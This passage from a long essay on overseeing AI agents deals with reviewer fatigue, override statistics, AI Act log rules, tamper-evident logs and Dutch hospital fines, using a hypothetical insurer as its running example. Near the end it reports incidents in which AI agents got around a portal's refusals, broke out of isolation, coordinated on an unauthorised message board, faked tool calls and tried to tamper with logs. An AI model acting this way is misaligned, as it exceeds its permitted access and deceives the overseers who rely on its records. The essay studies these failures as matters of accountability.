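Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software and can ask users for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans.

These data are Anthropic's own and come from coding, and the company published them to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automated check. Anthropic thinks most requests concerned safe, routine commands, so the 97 per cent is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

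Its experiment is more informative. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the low refusal rate probably exaggerates how careless a developer would be with her own files. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the insurer gives each handler about 62 files a day, although a refused claim takes more thought than a one-line command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

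In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers call the decline in attention "approval fatigue". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also said that over time they became less careful, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). Because the sample consists of failures, it cannot show how often review works.

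### What an override rate can hide

Suppose five of the insurer's 500 consequential decisions each day are wrong, and the handlers catch 70 per cent of these errors. They then override 3.5 decisions a day on average and approve 99.3 per cent, while handlers who never open a file approve 100 per cent. The difference is even harder to see in one person's daily record, because a careful handler with 62 files a day would override nothing on about 65 per cent of days.

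Over 25 working days, the careful team would change about 87 decisions and the careless team none, so a month of data can expose handlers who never change anything. It cannot show whether the others catch the errors. Leaving aside decisions that handlers change by mistake,

override rate = the agent's error rate × the share of errors the handlers catch.

The insurer knows only the left-hand side, and very different situations produce the same number.

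| Situation | Wrong proposals a day | Caught | Override rate | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful handlers | 5 | 3.5 | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| Good agent, nobody reads the files | 5 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| Poor agent, careless handlers | 35 | 3.5 | 0.7% | 31.5 |

The insurer in the last row wrongs about 21 times as many customers as the one in the first row, but a regulator who looked only at overrides could not tell them apart.

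A high override rate is no better as proof. Green reports that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and so detained more people. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the group that did best stopped 76 per cent of the forbidden requests but also refused 14 per cent of the permitted ones. At those rates, the insurer's handlers would correct about four of the five wrong decisions and wrongly change about 70 of the 495 right ones. They would override 15 per cent of the agent's proposals, and 19 in 20 of their changes would be mistakes. Real handlers would surely make fewer mistakes, because half of the requests in the experiment were forbidden and the participants were volunteers. But when errors are rare, reviewers who reject even a small share of good proposals can introduce more errors than they catch.

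To tell these cases apart, the insurer needs an independent measure of either the agent's errors or the handlers' catch rate. It can measure the catch rate by planting errors for the handlers to find. If they find 70 per cent of them, 3.5 overrides a day mean about five wrong proposals a day, and if they find 10 per cent, about 35. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The insurer also has to check whether each override was correct, for example by passing changed decisions to a colleague.

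Another way is to have a second person decide approved cases again, without seeing the agent's proposal or the first handler's decision. In 1,000 cases she should find about three errors if the handlers are careful, ten if nobody reads the files and 63 in the table's last row. At six minutes each, this takes 100 hours, or four hours a day over 25 working days. If she also misses 30 per cent of errors, she would find about two, seven and 44 respectively. The worst case would still be obvious, but chance could hide the difference between two and seven, so the insurer should add up the results over several months.

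### Remedies and how they performed

Many people who accept this evidence would rather improve review than give up on it. Giving reviewers better information is the remedy with the clearest support. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups and asked each person to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

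Participants who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0 per cent of the forbidden requests. The rate fell to 43.3 per cent among those who also saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 per cent with the user's original instruction and a full log. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence explaining what the action would do given the earlier steps, and approved 24.2 per cent. The benefit of adding this sentence is uncertain, as the adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. This group took 33 seconds, against 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. For the knee operation, the insurer's screen could show that the agent proposes to refuse the claim because the treatment began before the policy, and link to the page where it found the date.

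A clearer interface can also make people more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a technology company judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. With an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, they took about 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer instead of 271, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In an earlier trial of three designs, 12 participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when a flowchart showed the agent's process and 65 per cent when they saw a list of requirements. Several accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. The samples are small, but the results suggest a risk for an insurer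 whose agent writes a fluent account of how it reached each refusal.

Green is sceptical of explanations, which in some experiments made people trust wrong recommendations more. Asking reviewers to decide first seems more promising, and Green cites studies in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. The handler in the knee case did this when she noted a provisional view.

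Yan's experiment gives little support to the idea that handlers would be more careful if they had fewer cases. One group received 18 requests and approved 40 per cent of the actions that went too far. Another group set its own rules in advance, for example that the agent must ask before it spends money. These participants received about 11 requests and approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because participants never saw actions they had banned outright, and Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, but it does show that fewer requests don't guarantee careful review.

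Yan also did not test a queue of only difficult cases. According to the 2025 survey, difficult tasks can increase automation bias, but a queue with more errors may keep people alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task had come in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds, handlers who see mostly correct proposals will quickly become less alert.

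Training helps to a degree, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Feedback on actual mistakes looks more useful. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Participants did not check more often, but their checks were better aimed. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Expertise also mattered. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people. These results give the insurer a reason to tell handlers each week which errors they missed, and to keep health claims with people who understand them.

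None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers. Anthropic's figures suggest that a fresh reviewer would do better than a tired one, but even at the start of a session the testers stopped only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Nor did the experiments test adding a second reviewer, although the AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. If two handlers each catch 70 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 91 per cent. In practice they will tend to miss the same errors. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one hidden defect 75 per cent of the time and another 8 per cent of the time. Two independent reviewers would raise the first figure to 94 per cent but the second only to 15 per cent. Reviewers may also rely on each other, in which case the insurer would pay for another 50 hours a day and catch fewer errors than calculated.

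### Testing the reviewers before launch

Green opposes letting algorithms make government decisions without people. He proposes "institutional oversight", which makes the agency, rather than the individual official, answer for the choice of system. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency must justify the choice in a written report and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body must then approve the report. Green bases this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

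Who should decide depends on how much human judgment the decision requires and how far the agency can trust the algorithm. A reliable agent could settle the €240 physiotherapy refund largely on its own, because the tariff sets the amount. For a disputed operation, people would decide alone unless tests showed that they decide better with the agent's help. In Green's view, an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn.

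Others have made similar demands. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for it to require tests of human oversight.

The insurer has no city council to ask, but it could run the test. It could take 400 settled claims for which a panel of experts has established the correct outcome. Its handlers would decide half of them alone and half with proposals from the agent, some of which would be wrong. The agent must not have seen the original decisions, and no handler should get a claim she remembers. At six minutes per claim, the test would take 40 hours, less than the handlers spend on review in a day. If the handlers make more mistakes with the agent than without it, the insurer should not let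 the agent propose refusals, however good the review procedure looks in its impact assessment.

A good result would not stay valid indefinitely. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring after launch, partly because research showed that judges changed how they used risk scores over time. The agent changes too. If, after a model update from the supplier, the agent stops misreading amounts but starts overlooking second medical reports, the handlers' old catch rate is little evidence of how well they will catch the new errors.

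## What an agent's logs can and cannot prove

A test on 400 settled claims shows how well the insurer's handlers review in general. When a regulator asks what happened to particular customers on 3 March, the insurer has to turn to its logs, which contain an entry for each of its agent's 80,000 daily actions. Even a long, accurate log may not contain what the insurer needs to answer the regulator's question.

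### What the AI Act requires of logs

The AI Act's rules on logs bind only high-risk systems and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. They probably don't cover the insurer's claims agent, but they show how much detail EU legislators thought necessary. The European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the official text, requires a high-risk system to technically allow for the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation at the deployer. These purposes do not include proving that a person oversaw a particular decision.

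Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that search a crowd for a wanted face. Their logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other high-risk systems should record. The technical standards that might provide it are still drafts.

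Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Both articles mention data protection law in particular, since logs are personal data. Under Article 26(6), as the European Commission reproduces it, financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that EU financial services law requires of them. If the insurer's agent priced health cover, its logs would probably belong with that documentation.

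If the customer whose knee operation was refused on 3 March complains in October, an insurer that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum will already have deleted them. The limit to logs "under their control" can also leave a gap, because a supplier that runs the agent on its own servers may hold the only copy. The insurer must still show compliance under the GDPR, so its contract with the supplier should give it access to those logs.

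The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats log retention and documentation of human oversight as two separate gaps in deployers' evidence. For oversight, it wants a deployer to document the named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and the escalation route, and to record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A deployer could keep every log for six months without having any of this documentation.

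### One letter, logged twice

Take the husband who asks what the insurer has paid this year under the joint policy, and suppose that the insurer has no rule to stop the agent from mixing the spouses' claims. The agent sends him a summary that includes his wife's psychotherapy. A bare log entry for that action might read:

*3 March, 14:20:11. Claims agent. Request 48213. Send letter. Permitted.*

The log entry is correct, but it would look the same if the agent had written to the husband about his own dental refund, so nobody can tell from it which of the two letters went out.

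Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, holds that a record answers a yes-or-no question if some procedure can always get the right answer from its contents. If the question is whether two events were related in a certain way, the record must assign the events to the relevant legal category, for instance by marking the contents of a letter as health data. It must also include the relation itself, such as which file the contents came from. Without both, a record may raise a suspicion but cannot establish a finding.

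Janssen applies the criterion to four questions:

- **Did protected data leave the organisation?** A log that shows only that the agent sent something lacks both the type of data and whether the recipient was outside.
- **Could a human intervene?** The record needs to show that somebody had the authority to stop the action and a usable period in which to do it.
- **Did an information barrier hold?** A barrier separates information that must not mix, such as the two spouses' claims. The record has to link what the agent read to what it later sent.
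- **Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it?** The record has to show who granted the permission, what it covered, and that nobody had withdrawn it by then.

An enriched entry for the husband's letter could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Send letter, request 48213, 3 March, 14:20:11 |
| Data | Summary of paid claims, including health data about the wife |
| Recipient | Husband, postal address on file, outside the insurer |
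| Source | Wife's psychotherapy claims, opened by the agent at 14:19:52 |
| Authority | Key issued at 14:19:30 for all claims under the joint policy, not revoked |
| Human control | Held for two hours, supervisor on duty with power to stop the letter, no intervention, posted at 16:20:11 |

The last field needs a second entry, which the system adds when the letter is sent, because nobody should edit the first. A reader can answer all four questions from the two entries together, but none from the bare entry.

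| Question | Bare entry | Enriched entry |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave? | Unknown, a letter went out | Yes, the wife's health data |
| Could a human intervene? | Unknown | Yes, for two hours |
| Did the barrier between the spouses' claims hold? | Unknown | No |
| Was the agent's authority valid? | "Permitted", on an unknown basis | Yes, the key covered all claims under the policy |

The last answer is the most useful to a regulator. The agent had valid authority to open the wife's claims and still disclosed them to the wrong person. The fault therefore lies with whoever decided that a joint-policy key should open both spouses' files, and the insurer would have to change that setting.

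The log entry does not show that the supervisor looked at this letter. If health-related letters arrive evenly, about 17 are in the two-hour queue at any time, so she had a real chance to catch it. Janssen asks only whether a human could intervene, so a regulator who wants to know whether the supervisor did her job needs other evidence, such as how often she catches errors planted to test her.

### How far the criterion goes

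Janssen is the sole author of this technical report and has also published a design for records of this kind. He claims only that the two features are necessary, since a record can have both and still be incomplete, selective or false. He describes this as "legibility, not truthfulness". He does not say that the AI Act requires such records. In his reading, a bare log may satisfy Article 12 and still be no evidence that people could oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires.

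The argument is close to true by definition, since nobody can read a fact from a record that does not contain it. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if organisations' records already had these features. He plans to test it with three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit. One panel would see only an action log, another a log with links between events, and the third a log with both links and legal labels. Each participant could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the panel with only the action log did as well as the panel with both links and labels, the criterion would have failed. He has not yet recruited participants, so there are no results.

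A regulator rarely relies on a single record, so it may not need the enriched entry to investigate one complaint. For the husband's letter, it could work out all four answers from the bare entry if it also asked for the archived copy, the key's settings and the supervisors' rota. But if that takes half an hour per letter, checking a year's 73,000 health-related requests would take 36,500 hours, or about a year's work for twenty people. The enriched entry becomes useful when the insurer wants to find such letters before anybody complains.

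Much of the record would be easy to produce, because other systems already have the facts. The claims database holds psychotherapy claims in a table the insurer can mark as health data. The system that issues keys has their scope and expiry, and the rota shows who was on duty. The insurer should take the labels from these systems rather than from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood a document would also mislabel it. These labels can still be wrong. If the insurer classes a psychotherapist's invoice as payment data, the record will wrongly show that no health data left, and only somebody who opens the invoice will notice. A regulator should therefore check a few labels against the documents.

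The link between source and letter is harder to record. Once a language model has read both the wife's claims and the husband's, no field in the log shows which of them influenced a given sentence. Janssen excludes the model's internal state from his criterion, along with summaries that can't be traced to their sources and information that a person carries from one screen to another. The insurer can be cautious and treat everything the agent writes after opening a file as derived from that file. If the agent never opened the wife's claims during a request, the log can clear the insurer, because the letter could not contain what was in them unless the information reached the agent another way, for instance through its memory. If the agent did open them, the letter may or may not contain that information, and the log can only identify it as a letter to check.

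The criterion does not cover questions about patterns, such as whether the agent refuses older customers more often. Janssen leaves out fairness, robustness, non-discrimination, explainability and transparency because they describe many events or require judgement. A regulator needs statistics to assess these, and even a fairly plain log of outcomes may provide them if the insurer can link it to customers' ages.

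### Complete, unaltered, able to answer

Three properties of a log are easy to confuse, and an insurer's log can have any of them without the others. A log is complete if it contains every relevant event. It is unaltered if nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them. It can be used to answer a question if it has the labels and relations needed for the answer.

If the insurer protects its bare log so well that nobody can alter it, the entry for the husband's letter still doesn't show what he received. If the insurer has enriched entries for every letter but an administrator can edit them, a regulator would have a clear account of 3 March that somebody may have changed afterwards. The insurer could also keep enriched, protected entries for everything the agent does through the letter tool but have no record of other messages the agent sends through customers' online accounts,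 because nobody connected those accounts to the log.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to prove, because a missing entry may leave no trace in the log. Numbering the entries reveals a deletion in the middle but not an action that the system never recorded. The insurer can compare the log with records that other systems keep independently. If the agent's log shows 6,208 payments for 3 March and the bank executed 6,212, four payments need an explanation. The same comparison works for letters, using the print shop's count, and for opened files, using the database's records. A regulator could ask for these totals without seeing customers' names.

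### Entries that expose a change

Technology can do most for the second property. A tamper-evident log makes changes to its entries visible, though it does not prevent them. It relies on digests, short strings that a standard formula computes from data of any length. Changing one letter of the data changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same digest.

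In the simplest version each entry carries the digest of the one before it. If H is the formula and eₙ is the nth entry, the system computes

dₙ = H(eₙ, dₙ₋₁)

and stores dₙ in the next entry. Suppose an administrator replaces the supervisor's name in entry 40,000. The digest of the changed entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 40,001, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break at that point. To hide the change, he would have to recompute the digest of every later entry too.

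He can do that quickly if he controls the whole log, so the chain protects the insurer's customers only if somebody outside the insurer holds an earlier digest. The insurer could send the last digest of each day to its external auditor at midnight. The digest contains no customer data, and once the auditor has it, any change to the 3 March entries would produce a different final digest. The administrator could still change those entries before midnight, so sending a digest every hour would leave him less time to do so.

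In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log for AI agents on personal computers that arranges the digests in a tree. The system combines the digests of neighbouring entries in pairs, then combines the results in the same way until one digest remains. Anyone who holds this top digest can check a single entry using one neighbouring digest from each level. In Zhang's measurements, a proof for a log of 10,000 entries took 14 digests, or 448 bytes. By the same arithmetic, a proof for the insurer's six months of entries, about 14.7 million, would take 24 digests, or 768 bytes. A regulator could verify the entry for the husband's letter without receiving any other customer's entries.

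Zhang also changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the check detected the change. The other limits Zhang describes matter more for the insurer. The design protects the log against the agent but not against anyone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the tree. In a company, the people with that control work for the organisation under investigation. Zhang proposes adding special hardware and having outsiders hold copies of the top digest, but the system includes neither yet. It records what agents report doing but does not check whether they did it. The software also slowed badly as the log grew, and measuring it at 100,000 entries, which the insurer would reach on the second day, proved impractical.

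Zhang's system also omits rejected actions from its log by design, though a user could change this. Omitting them would be a mistake for the insurer, because the 14 actions its system blocked on 3 March are among its best evidence that the limits work.

### A signed record for each case

An insurer usually has to prove something about a claim, but an agent's logs are organized by session, and one claim may involve several sessions. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes that a program outside the agent write a signed statement when a piece of work is finished. The statement identifies the outcome, such as a software change or a customer's case, and lists the session logs behind it with their digests. It also records the model, the tools, the policies the agent received, an accountable owner, any human reviewers, the result, and the start and end times.

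Most of the proposal concerns agents that write software, but one example is close to the insurer's work. An agent receives a customer's refund request, applies a 14-day policy and refuses, all within 17 seconds. The signed statement lists a support department as the owner and no reviewer. If the insurer kept such records of its refusals, a regulator could easily see which ones no person had reviewed. The insurer could also set its letter tool to block each rejection until the signed statement names a reviewer, which would give it prior approval and evidence of that approval in the same step.

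However, the reviewer field records only a name, not what that person did. Each of the 500 approvals on 3 March would have put a name in it. In the proposal's example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. The statement also has no standard field for legal categories, so by Janssen's criterion it could connect a letter to the sessions behind it without showing that the letter contained health data.

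According to Kainan and Hershman, the signature shows that a known signer produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the statement includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true. If a session never reached the program that collects the logs, the record will not include it, and they insist that a missing record must not count as a pass. They also want the logs and the signing key kept where the agent's tools cannot reach them. Both work for JFrog, a software vendor, and they describe the components but do not report on them in operation.

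The signed statement could preserve some evidence after a log is deleted. Suppose the insurer erases a session log after a year, because it isn't allowed to keep health data longer, but keeps the statement. It can still show that a log existed, when the work took place and who the reviewer was. Nobody can check what the log contained, so before deleting the log, the insurer should extract the facts it will need to prove.

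### The agent's reasons in its own words

Kainan and Hershman want session logs to include the agent's chain of thought, the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. This text can appear to be the best evidence of why an agent made a decision. If the insurer's agent wrote "the treatment began before the policy, so the claim is excluded" just before it refused the knee operation, the insurer would seem to know the reason for the refusal.

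The reasons an agent logs for refusing a claim are weak evidence of what caused the refusal. A language model writes its reasons the way it writes a letter, by producing plausible text from what it has read, so they may not describe the actual process. They may omit an influence such as a hidden instruction in an attached PDF or a bias against invoices from small clinics that the model picked up in training. An explanation that the insurer requests afterwards is weaker still, because the model has no memory of the earlier session, so it rereads the file and writes a reason that fits the result. A claims handler can also misremember or invent her reasons, but a regulator can question her, and she is accountable for what she says.

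A well-worded explanation may also mislead the insurer's own reviewers, just as some of the employees accepted an agent's wrong answers because its process looked reasonable.

The insurer can test a stated reason by running the knee claim again, twenty times as it was and twenty times with a treatment date after the start of the policy. If the agent refuses 18 times in the first set and once in the second, the date very probably matters. If it refuses 18 times in both, the written reason did not explain the refusal. The insurer needs many runs because an agent can behave differently each time. It also needs the same model version, instructions and documents, which is a good reason to log them, although the supplier may have withdrawn the old model by the time the regulator asks.

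The written reasoning is still worth keeping as a lead. If the agent wrote that it could not open the surgeon's second report and would go on without it, the insurer can check the tool's own record to see whether the attempt failed, then look for other claims where the same thing happened.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its task was about public medical spending. Australia learned of the access 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

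OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs after another incident. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. They told the national cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account.

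OpenAI evidently had records of what its agent did in June, since it could trace the event in August, but for about eight weeks nobody had read them to find out what had happened. An insurer in that position would still have formally met a duty to keep logs. A regulator should therefore ask who reads the logs, how often, and how long the insurer took to notice its last serious error.

The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. A monitoring program can look for a series of refusals followed by a success, but this works only if the system logs the refusals and somebody receives the alert.

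OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. On its own, that statement is only as reliable as OpenAI's logs are complete. The defence minister, Richard Marles, offered a better reason to believe it. He said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual claims or medical histories, so the agent could not have opened any there. The insurer's table of what its agent's key can open gives the same kind of assurance. The parties' accounts differed in some respects. Services Australia said the agent had also written files to an internal server, and investigators were still examining that claim when Tom's Hardware reported it. When two organisations hold separate records of one event, a regulator should obtain both.

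OpenAI said four weeks passed between discovery and notice because it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An insurer depends on its supplier in the same way if only the supplier can see part of what the agent does. Their contract should require the supplier to give early notice of an incident, with the details to follow, and should name a person to receive it.

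The agent's logs also could not show when people learned of the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), emails and texts revealed the delays in Canberra. The insurer can make this easier to prove by recording when an alert first reached a person and what that person did next.

### What the agents wrote to each other

The other incident, in July 2026, also involved OpenAI. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent a total of six days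 at OpenAI's offices.

Much of the evidence came from the agents themselves. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, had exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. Logs kept separately for each agent could have shown it posting and reading, but an investigator needed the messages to see that the agents were working together. The insurer's agents might coordinate harmlessly, for instance by leaving notes for one another in a shared customer file. If the insurer logs only tool calls and not the contents of those notes, it may be unable to explain why one agent paid an invoice that another had rejected.

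Suppose each agent had posted 50 messages, or 60,000 in all. To read them all in their six days, the three investigators would each have had to average more than 3,300 a day. Nobody can read that many carefully, so conclusions about them have to rest partly on searches and selections, and a regulator should ask how the investigators searched and what they selected.

The case also shows why an agent's own transcript is not enough. Kainan and Hershman report that the investigators found faked tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation that the agents tried to tamper with logs. An entry that the payment system writes when it makes a payment is better evidence than the agent's statement that it has paid, and that entry should go straight to a store the agent cannot change.

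The investigators depended on OpenAI for access and disclosed the terms. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, while the published report gives its dates as 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. If a regulator asks an insurer for "the logs of the incident" rather than the logs of 3 March, the insurer chooses the period, which may not include the 27 February software update that began the fault.

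METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these investigations should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether agents deceived people or colluded. They should also find the root cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that narrower first investigations could provide the basic facts sooner. The insurer's logs could supply many of those facts for its own agent, such as the model version and the limits in force. If the agent began to misread treatment dates on the day of an update, the logs would show the date and the affected customers. They would not explain the error, because the insurer has no record of how the supplier or the model's developer changed the model.

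## What regulators have demanded of access records, and what such demands cost

Data protection authorities have little experience with AI agents' logs, but they have long dealt with employees who open files they have no reason to see. In June 2013 the Dutch authority reported on access to digital patient records and wanted healthcare institutions to check their logs systematically. It later fined two hospitals that had not done so. The insurer would face much the same questions about an agent that reads customers' files all day.

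### One patient's file

On 4 April 2018 the HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, reported that employees had looked at a well-known Dutch person's medical file without cause. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the hospital's inquiry found that 197 employees had opened the file, 100 of them unlawfully. The hospital later corrected the 100 to 85.

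The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, examined a hospital's logins, access rights, logging, log checks and staff awareness. The hospital said it logged every action in its patient records, and the fine it received did not concern the logging. Under the Dutch healthcare standard NEN 7513, a log must show what happened, when, in whose file and who the user was. If the user acted on someone else's behalf, the log must also name the person responsible, a field that would be useful for recording an agent's actions.

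The hospital rarely checked the log, though. Between January and October 2018 it checked entries for one file on its own initiative, the well-known patient's, and for six more because patients or employees asked. It planned to check six randomly chosen files a year from then on.

The hospital defended this number by saying that, for each line of the log, someone had to find out whether the user belonged to the patient's treatment team. The first three steps took about eight hours per file, a third to half of a full check. Six full checks would therefore take 96 to 144 hours a year, less than four weeks' work for one person. The authority considered six files plainly too few for a hospital with 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits a year. It also held that a hospital cannot justify a breach by claiming a lack of resources.

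The hospital had to explain how its checks would detect enough of the unlawful access, for instance by using a profile of warning signs. Random samples and checks after complaints were not sufficient, because neither is aimed at misuse. The authority did not demand that the hospital check every file, and said it could not set a number in advance because that depends on the method and the other safeguards.

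The authority was easier to satisfy about emergency access. An employee without the right to open a file could still do so after reading a warning and giving a reason. The hospital promised to check every such case weekly, and the authority accepted this without reservation.

On 18 June 2019 the authority fined the hospital €460,000. This was a basic fine of €310,000 plus two surcharges of €75,000 each, one for the seriousness of the breach and one for negligence. The fine also covered the lack of two-factor login, so we can't tell how much of it was for the unread logs. The authority gave the hospital fifteen weeks to fix both problems, after which the hospital would owe €100,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €300,000.

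The District Court of The Hague reduced the hospital's fine to €350,000 in 2021. According to Legal 500's *GDPR decisions* (2021), the court accepted the basic fine but thought the surcharges were too high, because the hospital had taken steps to keep out unauthorised staff and had improved its logins and checks during the objection period.

### Two samples in fifteen months

The second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, treats about 500,000 patients a year. The authority investigated after OLVG reported two cases of employees and working students looking at patients' files. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2020), dated 26 November, reports that OLVG had promised to analyse a representative sample of its log every four weeks but took only two samples in fifteen and a half months. The report on the first sample was a single page of figures and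 a graph, with no analysis. OLVG also checked eight individual files at patients' request and argued that these checks together amounted to another sample.

The authority rejected this and called the number of checks evidently insufficient, regardless of the hospital's own policy. It treated the hospital's failure to do the checks it had promised as a sign of serious negligence, which helped raise the fine to €440,000. An insurer that promises to review 10 per cent of its agent's requests but reviews 1 per cent would therefore be in a worse position than one that promises 1 per cent and reviews that many, although 1 per cent might still be too little.

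OLVG found a way to search its log with less work. From May 2020 it scored each access by how likely it was to be unlawful. At least every two weeks, employees picked a random day, reviewed its 50 highest-scoring accesses and investigated the suspicious ones. The authority considered the breach over but did not comment on the scoring method. The authority, which calls itself the Dutch DPA in English, announced that OLVG would not contest the fine.

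OLVG had also objected that the authority's use of evidence the hospital was obliged to produce infringed its right not to incriminate itself. The authority distinguished between material that exists anyway, such as a logging policy or a sample report, and explanations written for the investigation. It said it had not based the fine on explanations OLVG wrote in reply to its information request, though it did use statements employees made after being told of their right to silence. OLVG did not appeal, so no court reviewed this reasoning. If it is right, the insurer's log of 3 March could be used as evidence against the insurer. That may tempt a company to record less, but without records it may be unable to prove human oversight.

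### Who has to prove that the measures were adequate

In 2019 attackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, and the data of more than six million people appeared online. One of those people sued the agency for about €510 because she feared someone would misuse her data. The Bulgarian courts asked the CJEU who has to prove what in such a case.

In case C-340/21, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, the CJEU ruled on 14 December 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself show that the security measures were inadequate. But the controller, not the person who sues, must prove that they were appropriate, under the accountability rule in Article 5(2). National judges must examine the measures themselves, and an expert report is not always necessary or sufficient. The controller is not exempt from liability merely because a third party caused the leak. A well-founded fear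 of misuse can count as damage.

If the insurer's agent mails a customer's diagnosis to her old address and she sues, the insurer would have to show which measures it had and why they suited the risk. The misdirected letter would not prove that the measures were inadequate, but it would count against the insurer if nobody had kept a record of the settings in force that day or looked at the alerts.

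The ruling concerns damages claims and data security, so it does not settle who must prove that a handler genuinely reviewed a refusal. The same approach seems likely for that question, since the court relied on the general accountability rule. The CJEU held in *Deutsche Wohnen*, on 5 December 2023, that an authority may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach.

Employers can also have to pay damages when employees look at records out of curiosity. Oostveen and Rijsenbrij (2023), in *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier*, comment on a Dutch judgment that held the Bravis hospital liable after an employee unlawfully opened a patient's file.

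### What a customer may learn from the log
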